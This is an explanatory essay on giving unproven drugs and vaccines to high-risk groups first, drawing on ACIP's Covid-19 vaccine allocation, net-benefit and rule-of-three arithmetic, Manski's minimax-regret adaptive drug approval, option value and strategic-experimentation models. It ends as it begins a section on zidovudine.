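# Giving unproven interventions to high-risk groups first: the reasoning, the precedents and the limits

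## Why the people most at risk might go first

When a drug, vaccine or operation is first used in patients, nobody knows for certain how much good it does or how often it causes serious harm. Somebody has to choose those first patients. One option is to start with the people whom the disease is most likely to kill or badly injure, because they stand to lose most without the intervention. Doctors and regulators watch how that group fares, then extend the offer to people at lower risk, keep it limited to the first group, or stop offering it.

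Staged deployment means giving an intervention to one group after another, with a decision between groups. *Adaptive pathways*, from the European Medicines Agency, describes a version in which approval begins with a restricted set of patients and expands to wider ones. The agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, piloted the idea between March 2014 and August 2016. It received 62 applications from drug developers and picked 18 proposals for face-to-face meetings. Companies still had to meet its usual standard of showing that a product's benefits outweighed its risks, though at first only for the restricted group.

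"High-risk" here means at high risk from the disease, not from the treatment. For example, an 85-year-old in a care home is at high risk from Covid-19 whether or not a vaccine would harm her.

### Scarce doses and uncertain safety

People give two different reasons for putting high-risk groups first, and one committee vote shows both. On 1 December 2020, before the regulator had authorised any Covid-19 vaccine, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US government on vaccines, met to decide who should get the first doses. Dooling, McClung and colleagues (2020) report in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Interim Recommendation for Allocating Initial Supplies* that the committee voted 13–1 to start with about 21 million health care workers and about 3 million residents of long-term care facilities. Officials expected 40 million doses by the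 end of the month, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. At two doses each, that would cover 20 million people, fewer than the roughly 24 million in the two groups.

The US vaccine committee treated the first COVID-19 doses as a rationing problem. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) sets out the ethics, beginning with getting the most benefit from a limited stock. That principle takes into account a person's own risk and also a "multiplier effect", since a nurse who stays well can go on looking after other people. Health care workers therefore went to the front of the line, although other groups were dying in larger numbers. Dooling and colleagues reported 858 deaths among them by the start of December, compared with about 70,000 among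 residents of skilled nursing facilities by mid-November. Britain's vaccine committee, the JCVI, reasoned in much the same way. Its *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) gives the first priorities as preventing deaths and protecting health and care staff and systems.

Helen Keipp Talbot, a Vanderbilt University doctor who studies vaccines in older adults, cast the one vote against. According to CBS News' *CDC committee recommends health care workers and long-term care facility residents*, she had no reservations about health care workers. She worried about care home residents because nobody had tested the vaccines in people that frail. She told the committee it was entering a realm of "we hope it works, and we hope it's safe", according to KVIA's *Why vaccinate our most frail?*.

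If the factories had delivered enough doses for the whole country that week, there would have been no need to ration them, but Talbot's objection would still have applied. Conversely, when a long-proven antibiotic runs short, doctors have to decide who needs it most, but they aren't taking a chance on its safety.

When a treatment's safety is uncertain, the argument for starting with high-risk people is that they have the strongest reason to accept the risk. Someone with a 1 in 50 chance of dying from a disease can sensibly accept an unknown risk from the treatment that would be foolish for someone whose chance is 1 in 5,000. US drug rules use this reasoning. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it is flexible about drugs for life-threatening illnesses because doctors and patients will generally accept greater risks from them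 than from drugs for milder disease. Under a neighbouring rule, *Risk-benefit analysis in review of marketing applications for drugs*, the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its known and potential risks and the need to answer remaining questions, taking into account the severity of the disease.

The two reasons often favour the same people, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in how waiting affects everyone else. People who wait because doses are scarce simply lose out, whereas people who wait while safety is uncertain can benefit from seeing what happened to those who went first. The rest of the argument for staged deployment concerns uncertainty and starts with some arithmetic.

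### The net-benefit rule

Let d be a group's risk of the bad outcome if it goes without the intervention. Let e be the share of that risk the intervention removes, and h the rate at which the intervention itself causes serious harm. The net benefit is

e × d − h

and the rule is to treat a group when e × d is greater than h. Glasziou and Irwig (1995), in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*, offered this equation, which extends an earlier model by Lubsen and Tijssen, to doctors wondering whether a trial's result applied to the patient in front of them. Benefit rises with the patient's risk while harm stays roughly fixed. So the people in most danger have the most to gain, and below some level of danger the treatment does more harm than good.

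For example, suppose a vaccine prevents 80% of deaths from an infection. Without the vaccine, the infection would kill 2,000 of every 100,000 people in a high-risk group and 20 of every 100,000 in a low-risk group. The vaccine therefore saves 1,600 lives per 100,000 in the first group and 16 in the second. If it also killed 100 people per 100,000, it would still save far more people than it killed in the first group, but in the second it would kill about six times as many as it saved.

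The calculation holds e constant across groups, rather than the number of deaths prevented, because a fixed number can give impossible results. Glasziou and Irwig illustrate this with a treatment that cuts a death rate from 12% to 9%. If the same drop of three percentage points applied to everyone, patients with a 2% risk would end up with a death rate of minus 1%. A constant 25% reduction would give them a rate of 1.5%.

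The main example is warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to strokes from blood clots, and warfarin cut their stroke rate by about 73% across five trials. It also causes bleeding inside the skull, which killed every warfarin patient in the trials who suffered it. To weigh strokes against deaths, the analysis counted about four strokes as equal to one death, based on quality-of-life measurements. On that basis, benefit and harm balance when a patient's risk of stroke is between 2% and 3% a year. In one of the trials, about 42% of the patients had none of the three main clinical risk factors and were roughly at that balance point. A heart ultrasound could identify a smaller group, 26% of the patients, for whom the harm clearly outweighed the benefit. Even so, the trial's overall result was strongly positive. *Multivariable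 risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* points out that a few patients who benefit a great deal can pull up the average for everyone.

The rule gives equal weight to a death the intervention causes and a death it prevents, but many people do not. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) considers a decision-maker who counts each person harmed twice as heavily as each person helped, which changes the test to e × d > 2h. It applies this test to a trial of high-dose vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deaths fell significantly in the trial, but by the paper's method, the best-fitting explanation of the data was that the vitamin would save 21 of the patients and kill the other 7. Ten larger trials later gave mixed results. With the double weighting, the invented vaccine's harm rate must be below 8 per 100,000 to pass the test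 for the low-risk group, and below 800 per 100,000 for the high-risk group.

So far we have assumed that e and h are the same for everybody, but Glasziou and Irwig tell doctors to check both. They warn, for example, about class I antiarrhythmics, drugs that steady the heartbeat, in patients who had survived a heart attack. Across 13 trials, these drugs raised the death rate in low-risk patients and lowered it only in those with a yearly risk of death above 15%. A fixed harm and a proportional benefit, as in the net-benefit rule, could explain this pattern. It is also a reason for caution about staging, because good results in the sickest patients would have been a poor guide to the rest.

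It is also uncertain whether the sickest people gain most. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) derives a curved relationship in which people at moderate risk benefit more than people at either extreme, but presents it as a hypothesis. A more familiar worry is that most vaccines work much less well in frail old people than in fit people of the same age, as Kelly Moore of the Immunization Action Coalition told CNN in a story that KVIA ran.

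### What a trial can rule out

The best estimates of e come from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to get either the intervention or a dummy or the usual care. The two groups then differ only by chance, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the intervention is the cause.

The FDA's *Step 3* describes the phases of these studies. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and spot immediate side effects, but cancer drugs go straight to patients with the cancer in question. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3, which supplies most of the safety data, has 300 to 3,000 participants and runs for one to four years. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get past the first phase, 33% past the second and 25–30% past the third. Phase 4 studies follow approval.

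These numbers are large enough to measure a large benefit, but the trial may contain no cases of a rare harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains how to interpret such a result, using a rule from the Canadian statistician James Hanley and a co-author. If the true rate of an event is h, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − h)^n. The rule uses the value of h at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For n above about 30, this value is very close to 3/n, which is why the method is called the rule of three.

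Some surgeons had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

Suppose that 15,000 people receive the invented vaccine in a trial and none has a serious reaction. Three divided by 15,000 is 20 per 100,000, so h is probably below that. If h is at that limit, the low-risk group fails but the high-risk group passes easily. The high-risk group would still pass if e dropped from 80% to a little over 1%, which largely answers the worry about frail patients. If a million high-risk people then receive the vaccine, again without a serious reaction, the limit falls to 0.3 per 100,000.

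| Group | Disease risk d | Deaths prevented (e × d) | Net benefit if h = 20 | Net benefit if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 1,600 | +1,580 | +1,599.7 |
| Low-risk | 20 | 16 | −4 | +15.7 |

*All figures per 100,000 people.*

The −4 uses the ceiling from the rule of three, and the true harm rate may be far lower, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a ceiling in later decisions out of caution may backfire, and recommends a full estimate that draws on everything known beforehand. A crude version of that estimate assumes that every harm rate was equally likely before the trial. After 15,000 results with no harm, the expected rate is then about 7 per 100,000. That is below 16, so on average the low-risk group would do better to take the vaccine at once. Counting harms double gives about 13,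 still below 16.

So making low-risk people wait needs a different justification. One possibility is a strong aversion to the worst case, as in the minimax-regret rule, which picks the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Another is the value of learning. If a million high-risk people are going to take the vaccine anyway, for good reasons of their own, low-risk people can learn a great deal by waiting a few months.

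### What comes to light after licensing

If a harm affects 1 in 50,000 people who receive a vaccine, a trial that vaccinates 3,000 people has about a 6% chance of including even one case, and a trial that vaccinates 15,000 has about a 26% chance. So regulators can do everything properly and still license a product before its rarest harms have appeared. Trials also leave people out. Glasziou and Irwig note that trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks often excluded patients with a history of stomach ulcers, because those patients were prone to major bleeding.

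Once a product is on the market, much of the safety evidence comes from passive reporting, in which doctors and patients report injuries they suspect it caused and the authorities look for patterns. In active monitoring, investigators follow a defined group and record whatever happens to its members. ACIP's members asked for extra active monitoring in care homes, where the vaccines had no track record.

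Passive reporting weakens the second step of the worked example. If doctors report only one serious reaction in ten, having no reports from a million recipients is about as informative as finding no reactions among 100,000 closely observed recipients. The ceiling on h is then 3 per 100,000 instead of 0.3, and the low-risk group still passes. If doctors report only one in a hundred, the ceiling is 30 per 100,000 and the group fails.

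The high-risk people who go first are also the most likely to suffer injuries that would have happened without the intervention. Before the Covid-19 vaccinations began, Moore told the public to expect some care home residents to die within a day or two of the shot, because people often die in care homes. An extra 20 deaths per 100,000 would be very hard to detect against that background without an unvaccinated group for comparison. Finding no harm in a high-risk group is therefore the strongest evidence of safety when the possible harm is distinctive, such as an unusual type of blood clot, and fairly weak evidence when the harm would look like the ordinary decline of sick people.

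In October 2026 HHS (2026), the US health department, announced measures on vaccine injuries, including an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). The payments may well lead doctors to report cases they would otherwise have let pass. They will probably also bring in more reports of events the vaccines didn't cause, and they will make new counts hard to compare with old ones. Jake Scott, a physician, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the new system will make the evidence worse.

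Even if the reporting is perfect and the million recipients really came to no harm, the low-risk group passes only if h is the same in both groups. The recipients were high-risk people, who may be older, sicker, or more likely to have had the infection before. Any of these traits can be an effect modifier, meaning that it changes how much the intervention helps or harms. A vaccine could be almost harmless at 80 but injure 20 in every 100,000 people at 25, and giving it to a million 80-year-olds would not reveal that. If the two groups overlap, statisticians can sometimes reweight the first group's results to fit the second. Otherwise, the results are weak evidence about the people next in line. The record of staged deployment, from the first HIV drug to the recent vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, is largely a test of whether h is the same in both groups.

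### Other orders

There are at least four alternatives to giving an intervention to high-risk people first. Offering it to everyone at once gets the benefit to people soonest, but exposes low-risk people to harm that may outweigh the benefit to them, which is 16 lives saved per 100,000. Giving it to nobody until there is proof avoids any harm from the intervention, but in the meantime 1,600 of every 100,000 high-risk people die whom the vaccine would have saved. Starting with healthy volunteers, which Talbot described as the tradition in vaccine testing, makes side effects easier to recognise, but the volunteers have little to gain.

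The last policy is to set the order by lottery, so that the people still waiting form a fair comparison group for those already treated. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) recommends assigning whole metropolitan areas by lottery when testing measures against flu, because flu spreads between treated and untreated neighbours and makes the difference between them harder to detect.

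## Models of deciding in stages and of waiting for others

Some economists model staged deployment from the position of a planner, such as a national health service, who decides how many people get an unproven intervention and when. Others model the choices of the people offered the intervention, who can each accept it now or wait until someone else has tried it. The planner's problem is simpler because the patients do as the planner decides.

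### How large a share to treat

Suppose a planner knows how well patients do under the status quo, because doctors have used it for years. Call this value a, which could be the share of patients who survive. For the new treatment, the planner knows only a worst case, L, and a best case, U. If L is above a, the new treatment is better even at its worst, and everyone should have it. If U is below a, nobody should. If a lies between L and U, the choice is difficult because either treatment could be better.

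Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has written about this case for two decades. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, applies the minimax-regret rule to it. Regret here is the gap between what the planner achieves and what a planner with full knowledge would have achieved. Let s be the share of patients who receive the new treatment. If it turns out to be worse than the status quo, the treated patients have lost by it, and the total loss is at most (a − L) × s. If it turns out to be better, the untreated patients have missed out, and the loss is at most (U − a) × (1 − s). Raising s makes the first loss larger and the second smaller. The worst possible loss is therefore smallest where the two are equal, which happens at

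s = (U − a) / (U − L)

In a high-risk group, 20% might survive under the status quo and between 30% and 70% with the new treatment. L (30%) is above a (20%), so the planner treats everyone. In a low-risk group, 95% might survive under the status quo and between 85% and 99% with the treatment. The formula then gives the share to treat as 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%. Treating the whole group could cause up to 10 extra deaths per 100 people, and treating no one could lead to up to 4 avoidable deaths per 100. If a lottery picks 29% for treatment, the loss can't exceed 2.9 deaths per 100 people, whether the treatment helps or harms.

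Under minimax regret, the first stage includes the whole high-risk group and some of the low-risk group, so this is not quite a policy of high-risk people first.

The formula also applies to the hypothetical vaccine that prevents 16 deaths per 100,000 low-risk people. After a trial of 15,000 people without a serious reaction, its net benefit in that group lay between −4 and +16, against zero for the status quo, so the formula gives 16 / 20, or 80%. The −4 assumes a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, the ceiling at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the ceiling is about 31 per 100,000, the worst case falls to about −15, and the share drops to 52%. A planner who keeps the first ceiling but gives double weight to each death from the vaccine gets 40%. Somebody has to choose L and U before using the formula, and the answer varies a good deal with the choice.

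### Two rival rules

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares minimax regret with two other rules. A planner who maximises expected welfare gives a probability to each possible value of the new treatment and picks the treatment with the higher average value. A maximin planner picks the treatment with the better worst case. In this setting, each of these two rules assigns everyone to a single treatment.

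| Rule | Low-risk group, 95% survive untreated, 85–99% treated | Low-risk group, invented vaccine after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | Nobody (average 92%, if all values are equally likely) | Everybody (average about +9 per 100,000) |
| Maximin | Nobody | Nobody |
| Minimax regret | 29% | 80% |

All three rules lead to treating everyone in the high-risk group, because even the worst case for that group is better than the status quo. The rules differ only for low-risk people.

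Manski prefers minimax regret when a planner has no sound basis for the probabilities. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) illustrates the rule with "x-pox", an invented disease that infects everyone and kills all who don't get an effective treatment. There are two treatments, one of which always works and one of which never does, and nobody knows which is which. Minimax regret gives each treatment to half the population, so exactly half survive. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors, and thinks one treatment even slightly more likely to work, gives it to everybody, so either everyone survives or everyone dies. That choice follows from valuing each life equally however many others die. A planner can reasonably drop that assumption while keeping the same probabilities, and would then split the population if losing everybody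 seemed much more than twice as bad as losing half.

The opposite objection is that planners usually know something about the probabilities. After 15,000 clean results, a harm rate close to the ceiling is possible but unlikely, yet minimax regret gives it full weight.

Maximin is the least useful rule for staged deployment. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study planners whose data are noisy and only partly relevant to the people they have to treat. They prove that a maximin planner keeps the status quo whatever the results. In the worst case the new treatment is harmful, and noisy results will sometimes make a harmful treatment look good, so the planner never adopts it. Such a planner has no reason to test the treatment on a first group, because no result would lead them to use it more widely.

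They also found that minimax regret doesn't always pick out a single plan. If the data leave enough uncertainty about the people who come next, infinitely many plans achieve the same smallest worst-case regret, and these can lead to quite different decisions on the same evidence. All of them use a lottery to choose the policy for at least some results. The paper singles out the plan that uses a lottery least often, because officials may find it hard to randomise a policy.

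### Revising the share as results arrive

In Manski's adaptive version, a new cohort of patients falls ill each year, and the planner uses the latest limits on the new treatment's average outcome to reset the share of patients who receive it. His main example is a life-threatening disease. Patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nobody knows anything about the new drug at first, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. The true average is 4.3 years, but the planner learns this only gradually, as the first patients reach each anniversary.

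| Year | Possible average survival on the new drug (years) | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The dip after the first year is odd, because 10% of patients on the new drug had died, compared with 20% on the old treatment. But the formula uses the results only to rule out possible outcomes. The first year's results cut the possible gain over the old treatment by a third, from 1.5 years to 1, and the possible loss by only a quarter, from 3.5 years to 2.6. Most doctors would have taken a halved death rate as a reason to expand use of the drug, and so would a planner working with probabilities.

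Slow learning can also prolong a mistake. In a second example, the treatment costs $5,000 and gives patients with a chronic disease a little extra healthy life over twenty years. If society values a healthy year at $10,000, the treatment isn't worth its price, but 65% of patients get it at the start. Because the limits narrow gradually, the share is 74% in year 12 and doesn't fall to zero until year 18.

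Manski stresses that the adaptive rule treats each cohort as well as current knowledge allows and requires none to sacrifice for later ones. He cautions that the rule may not be the best one for a planner who cares about all the cohorts together, a problem he leaves open. He also limits the claim that nobody makes a sacrifice to common conditions, where even a small share of patients produces plenty of evidence. With a rare disease, the planner may have to choose between treating today's patients as well as possible and learning more for tomorrow's.

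### Approving a drug in part

Manski describes FDA drug approval as a yes-or-no decision. Before it, a few thousand trial volunteers receive the drug. Afterwards, either doctors can prescribe it freely or nobody can have it. If the trial results are misleading, a bad drug can reach the whole patient population at once, or a good drug can be rejected. Nobody then takes the rejected drug, so no later evidence can correct the error. Many trials are also too short to measure the outcomes that matter to patients, such as heart attacks, so they measure surrogate endpoints instead, such as cholesterol levels.

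Manski proposes longer final trials that run until they have measured the real outcome. During a trial, the company would hold licences to sell up to a fixed quantity for a fixed time, perhaps a year. Each year it would report its latest results, an expert board would use them to set new best and worst cases, and the FDA would calculate the next quantity from the formula. When the trial ended, the agency would either lift the limit or stop sales. Companies and patient groups have often pressed for shorter trials, but Manski guesses that they would accept longer ones if early sales gave patients some access and companies some income.

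Regulators have tried licences that widen in steps, which restrict who may take a drug. Manski's main version instead restricts how much of the drug the company may sell, though he mentions limiting it to patients with particular characteristics as a variation.

Manski regards limited sales as second best to a lottery that would divide all patients with a condition between the old treatment and the new one. When a company sells a limited quantity, prices, insurers and doctors determine who gets the drug, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways that affect how they fare. A lottery removes that difference. Because it draws on all patients, it also avoids a weakness of ordinary trials, which observe only people who volunteer, take the treatment as instructed and stay to the end. Manski also sees an advantage in everyone knowing which treatment they are taking, as they do in normal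 care. This is more doubtful, because researchers hide the treatment in trials to keep hopes and fears from influencing the results, and reports of side effects are easily influenced.

He thinks centralised systems, such as Britain's National Health Service or the US system for military veterans, could run lotteries like this for drugs that are already approved.

### What it is worth to wait

In all these models each cohort needs treatment in the year it falls ill, so nobody can wait. That is realistic for cancer, but a healthy person considering a vaccine can postpone the decision. The theory of when to wait comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, as did Claude Henry.

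Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a piece of wild land that its owner can preserve or permanently develop in each of two periods. The land's second-period value under each use is unknown until that period begins. An owner who preserves the land now can choose the better use once the values are known, and so expects the average of the best outcomes. An owner who decides for both periods today can only choose the use with the best average outcome, which is never higher. The difference is the option value of holding back. Fisher argues that this is a value of information, which only someone who has kept the choice open can gain.

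The same reasoning applies to an intervention whose harm can't be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does 100 units of harm to each person who takes it, and a 90% chance that it is safe. Either way, it brings each of them 8 units of benefit in each of two periods. Taking it at once is worth 16 − 10 = 6 on average. Someone who waits one period and learns in the meantime whether it is safe will take it only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, measures the option value as the gain over the best decision one could make without waiting, which here is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2.

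The OECD chapter lists three conditions for such a gain: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a real prospect of learning. If nothing will be learned in the meantime, waiting brings only a loss. The chapter also notes that delay can itself do permanent damage, as in climate policy. Waiting for safety data is likewise irreversible for someone who dies of the disease in the meantime. If the benefit per period is 20 instead of 8, going ahead at once is worth 30 and waiting is worth only 18.

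### Who goes first when people choose for themselves

The value of 7.2 depends on somebody else going first. To see who will, let b be a person's benefit per period, p the chance that the intervention is harmful, and H the size of the harm. If nobody can learn anything, a person accepts when 2b is greater than pH, which is the net-benefit rule spread over two periods. With p = 0.1 and H = 100, that means b above 5. A person who can watch others compares 2b − pH with (1 − p) × b, and goes first only if

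b > pH / (1 + p)

which comes to about 9.1. People with a benefit between 5 and 9.1 would accept if they were on their own, but hold back if they expect someone else to try it.

| Benefit per period (b) | Go at once | Wait and learn from others | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +30 | +18 | Go first |
| 8 | +6 | +7.2 | Wait |
| 3 | −4 | +2.7 | Wait |

Suppose everyone's benefit is 8. If they all wait for each other, nobody has learned anything when the second period begins. Accepting then would be worth 8 − 10 = −2, so they all refuse and get nothing, although each could have had 6 by going ahead alone.

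Complete deadlock is unlikely to last, because anyone who realises that nobody else is moving has a reason to go. But the outcome is still poor. If one person's experience is enough to settle the question and everyone follows the same strategy, people will wait only if there is at least a five in six chance that someone else will go, since 5/6 × 7.2 = 6. In a population of 1,000, that means an average of fewer than two pioneers and about a one in six chance of none. Everyone's expected gain is 6, the same as if learning from others were impossible. Drawing lots to choose a single pioneer would raise the average gain to almost 7.2.

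Differences in risk can solve this problem. High-risk people have the largest b, and those with b above 9.1 take the intervention first because it is in their own interest, whatever anyone else does. Everyone else can then wait, and people with b of 3, who would never have accepted the intervention without evidence, take it if it proves safe. The order is the same as under staged deployment, but no planner is needed.

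More people wait when the evidence arrives quickly relative to how long the benefit lasts. If the evidence arrives after one period and the benefit lasts two, people wait when their total benefit is between 10 and 18. If the benefit lasts ten periods, the range is 10 to about 53. Waiting therefore makes most sense for interventions such as vaccines with long protection, where a person gives up a few months of protection out of many years.

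The first group selected itself, so its members may not react to the intervention as those who wait would. So far p has been the chance that the intervention harms everybody. If harm to the first group and harm to the next group are independent, the others learn nothing from the first group's good result. Someone with a benefit of 8 who waits, sees no harm and therefore takes the intervention expects 8 − 10 = −2. Taking it at the start would have been worth 6, and refusing it would have been worth zero. If there is an even chance that the result carries over, and people can tell whether it does, waiting is the best choice only for those with a benefit below about 6.5, down from 9.1.

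Montiel Olea and colleagues show how to quantify this with the example of a policymaker who has results from several other countries and must decide whether to adopt the same policy at home. They assume that the policy's effect can differ between two places only by a limited amount for each unit of difference between them. For the invented vaccine, the unit could be a year of age. Suppose a million 80-year-olds have taken it safely, which puts a ceiling of 0.3 per 100,000 on their harm rate, and the next group is 25-year-olds, among whom it prevents 16 deaths per 100,000. The results at 80 guarantee a net benefit at 25 only if the harm rate rises by less than about 0.29 per 100,000 for each year between them. Justifying such a limit would take biological knowledge, because it can't be worked out from the first group's results.

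### Experiments as a shared resource

Game theorists had analysed this kind of waiting in general terms before anyone applied the analysis to vaccines. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extend the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between a slot machine with a known payout and one with an unknown payout, to several gamblers who watch each other play. Each trial of the unknown machine gives everybody information, so each gambler is tempted to leave the trials to the others. But if one gambler's results today encourage the others to experiment tomorrow, that gambler learns from their trials too, and this prospect makes each gambler more willing to start.

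*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) uses the example of several health authorities that have an established drug and a new one, which is either much better or useless. A good new drug produces its first success after a random delay, and a useless one never does. The authorities see each other's results, so they grow more pessimistic together as time passes without a success.

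The paper works out how low the chance that a new drug is good must fall before authorities should stop using it. Suppose a good new drug is worth twice as much as the old one, and the authorities discount the future at the same rate as a good drug produces successes. An authority that cares only about today's patients stops when the chance falls below one half. One that also values what it may learn continues until the chance falls to one third. Ten authorities acting together should continue until it falls to one in twelve, because each success informs all ten. But if each acts for itself and they all behave alike, they stop at one third, the same point as a single authority that values learning.

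Taking turns helps, and the more evenly the authorities share the experimenting, the faster they learn. If they swap roles often enough, experimenting a little less each time, they can get close to the right total amount, though still too slowly. The encouragement that Bolton and Harris found disappears here, because after the first success nobody has anything left to learn from the others' trials. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) gives one of two players a better means of exploring the risky option. In all the equilibria it studies, the players do the same total amount of experimenting, but the speed varies.

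It is more natural to model an intervention's harm as bad news. Keller and Rady (2015) study players who learn how often a new technology fails by watching for breakdowns. The players grow more confident the longer the technology is used without one. A vaccine's safety record builds up in this way, but so can a false sense of safety if the early users are people in whom the harm is rare. The model of Keller, Rady and Cripps can't show that danger, because it assumes that the risky option is good for all the players or bad for all of them.

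Vaccination adds a second reason to hold back, since people who skip a vaccine can still benefit if their vaccinated neighbours don't infect them. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods*, a review of these games, Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues (2019) note that people can reverse a decision to decline a vaccine but not a decision to take one.

Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Vaccination Games with premature vaccines to combat ongoing deadly pandemic*, modelled a vaccine that arrives before anyone has good evidence about it. In their model, the fear of side effects shrinks as the vaccinated share of the population grows. Some people's chance of accepting the vaccine is proportional to the share already vaccinated. Others also become more likely to accept as that share grows, but only up to a point, after which they begin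 to rely on other people's protection. In both cases, if nobody has had the vaccine, nobody ever will, so somebody with a different motive has to start. Some patterns of behaviour eliminated the disease, but unless it would have died out without a vaccine, none of those patterns was stable, because a few people could do better for themselves by acting differently. A more plentiful supply led to more infection in the long run, because people who expected another chance delayed vaccination. The paper also mentions an earlier model of a "wait and see" equilibrium, in which people choose one of 53 weeks for their vaccination.

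In Singh and colleagues' model, every vaccinated person is equally reassuring, so a 25-year-old is reassured as much by a vaccinated care home resident as by a vaccinated person of the same age.

### Objections to lotteries and sales limits

A lottery among low-risk people would produce evidence about them, which treating high-risk volunteers may not. Manski says he has found it controversial to suggest one, because it gives different treatment to people who are alike in every way the planner can observe. He replies that a lottery treats people equally before the draw, when everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but not afterwards, when they receive different ones. He accepts that democracies usually insist on equal treatment in outcome, as in tax law, but lists cases where they accept equal chances instead, such as jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft. Randomised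 trials also give patients equal chances but different treatments. Medical ethics allows them only when nobody knows which treatment is better, and minimax regret divides patients only in that situation.

That is a fair answer to the charge of inequality, but trials also depend on consent, and here the comparison is weaker. Manski says that democracies can't ordinarily force people into experiments, and a low-risk person who is free to wait may do better by refusing random assignment. In the table above, someone with a benefit of 3 expects to lose 4 by going first and to gain 2.7 by waiting, so the assurance that nobody makes a sacrifice no longer holds once patients can postpone the decision. Offering an intervention by risk group avoids the problems of both inequality and consent, since people generally accept that patients with different needs get different treatment, and the first group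 has its own reasons to agree. However, the resulting evidence comes from people who may not resemble the next group.

Manski also concedes that dividing a population between treatments doesn't suit cases where what one person receives affects everybody else. His example is carbon emissions, which warm the whole planet whoever produces them. A vaccine that blocks transmission has the same problem in a milder form. If 29% of a town are vaccinated, the other 71% catch the disease less often, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccine's effect.

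A more practical objection is that doctors and pharmacies may not respect limits on sales. Manski replies that a single limit on the total is fairly easy to police, because the regulator need only monitor overall pharmacy sales. Separate limits for different groups, such as a rule that puts high-risk people first, are harder to police because somebody must record who received each prescription. As alternatives, he suggests authorising only some doctors to prescribe the drug or taxing its sale at a rate that brings use down to the intended level. In the slides for a later talk, also called *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, he still listed as open questions how sales licences would work and how they would affect the development of new drugs. His scheme could encourage or discourage development, because a company would earn money sooner but would have to pay for longer trials and might sell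 only a fraction of what full approval would allow.

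## Zidovudine and idelalisib: drugs that moved from the sickest patients to healthier ones

People who wait to see how a drug works in others learn something useful only if it would work the same way in them. Doctors initially gave zidovudine (AZT), the first HIV drug, and idelalisib, a blood cancer drug, to very sick patients and saw deaths fall sharply. They then tried each drug in people whose illness was less advanced. Neither helped these healthier patients as much as the early results had suggested, and idelalisib probably killed some of them.

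### The 1986 trial of zidovudine

HIV destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that direct the rest of the immune system. Once few are left, a stage called AIDS, infections that a healthy person would barely notice can be fatal. Patients in the 1980s could expect to live for about a year, according to *The Latest Trends and Evolution of HIV Medication Management*. Chemists first made zidovudine in 1964, hoping it would treat cancer. It turned out to stop HIV from copying itself, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began testing it in patients.

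The main trial enrolled 282 people with AIDS or the severe symptoms that come before it, and was planned to last 24 weeks. The patients had very low CD4 counts and a high risk of Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly attacks people with failing immune systems. One of the 145 people taking AZT died, compared with 19 of the 137 taking a placebo, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*. The difference was so large that the organisers stopped the trial early, according to *When to start antiretroviral therapy*.

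Without AZT, patients had about a 14% risk of dying in less than six months. AZT prevented about 13 deaths per 100 patients, net of any it caused. Under the net-benefit rule, that gain outweighed some severe side effects. AZT damages the bone marrow, where the body makes blood. About a quarter of patients on AZT developed serious anaemia, compared with 4% on placebo, and about a fifth needed repeated blood transfusions.

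### The argument over early access

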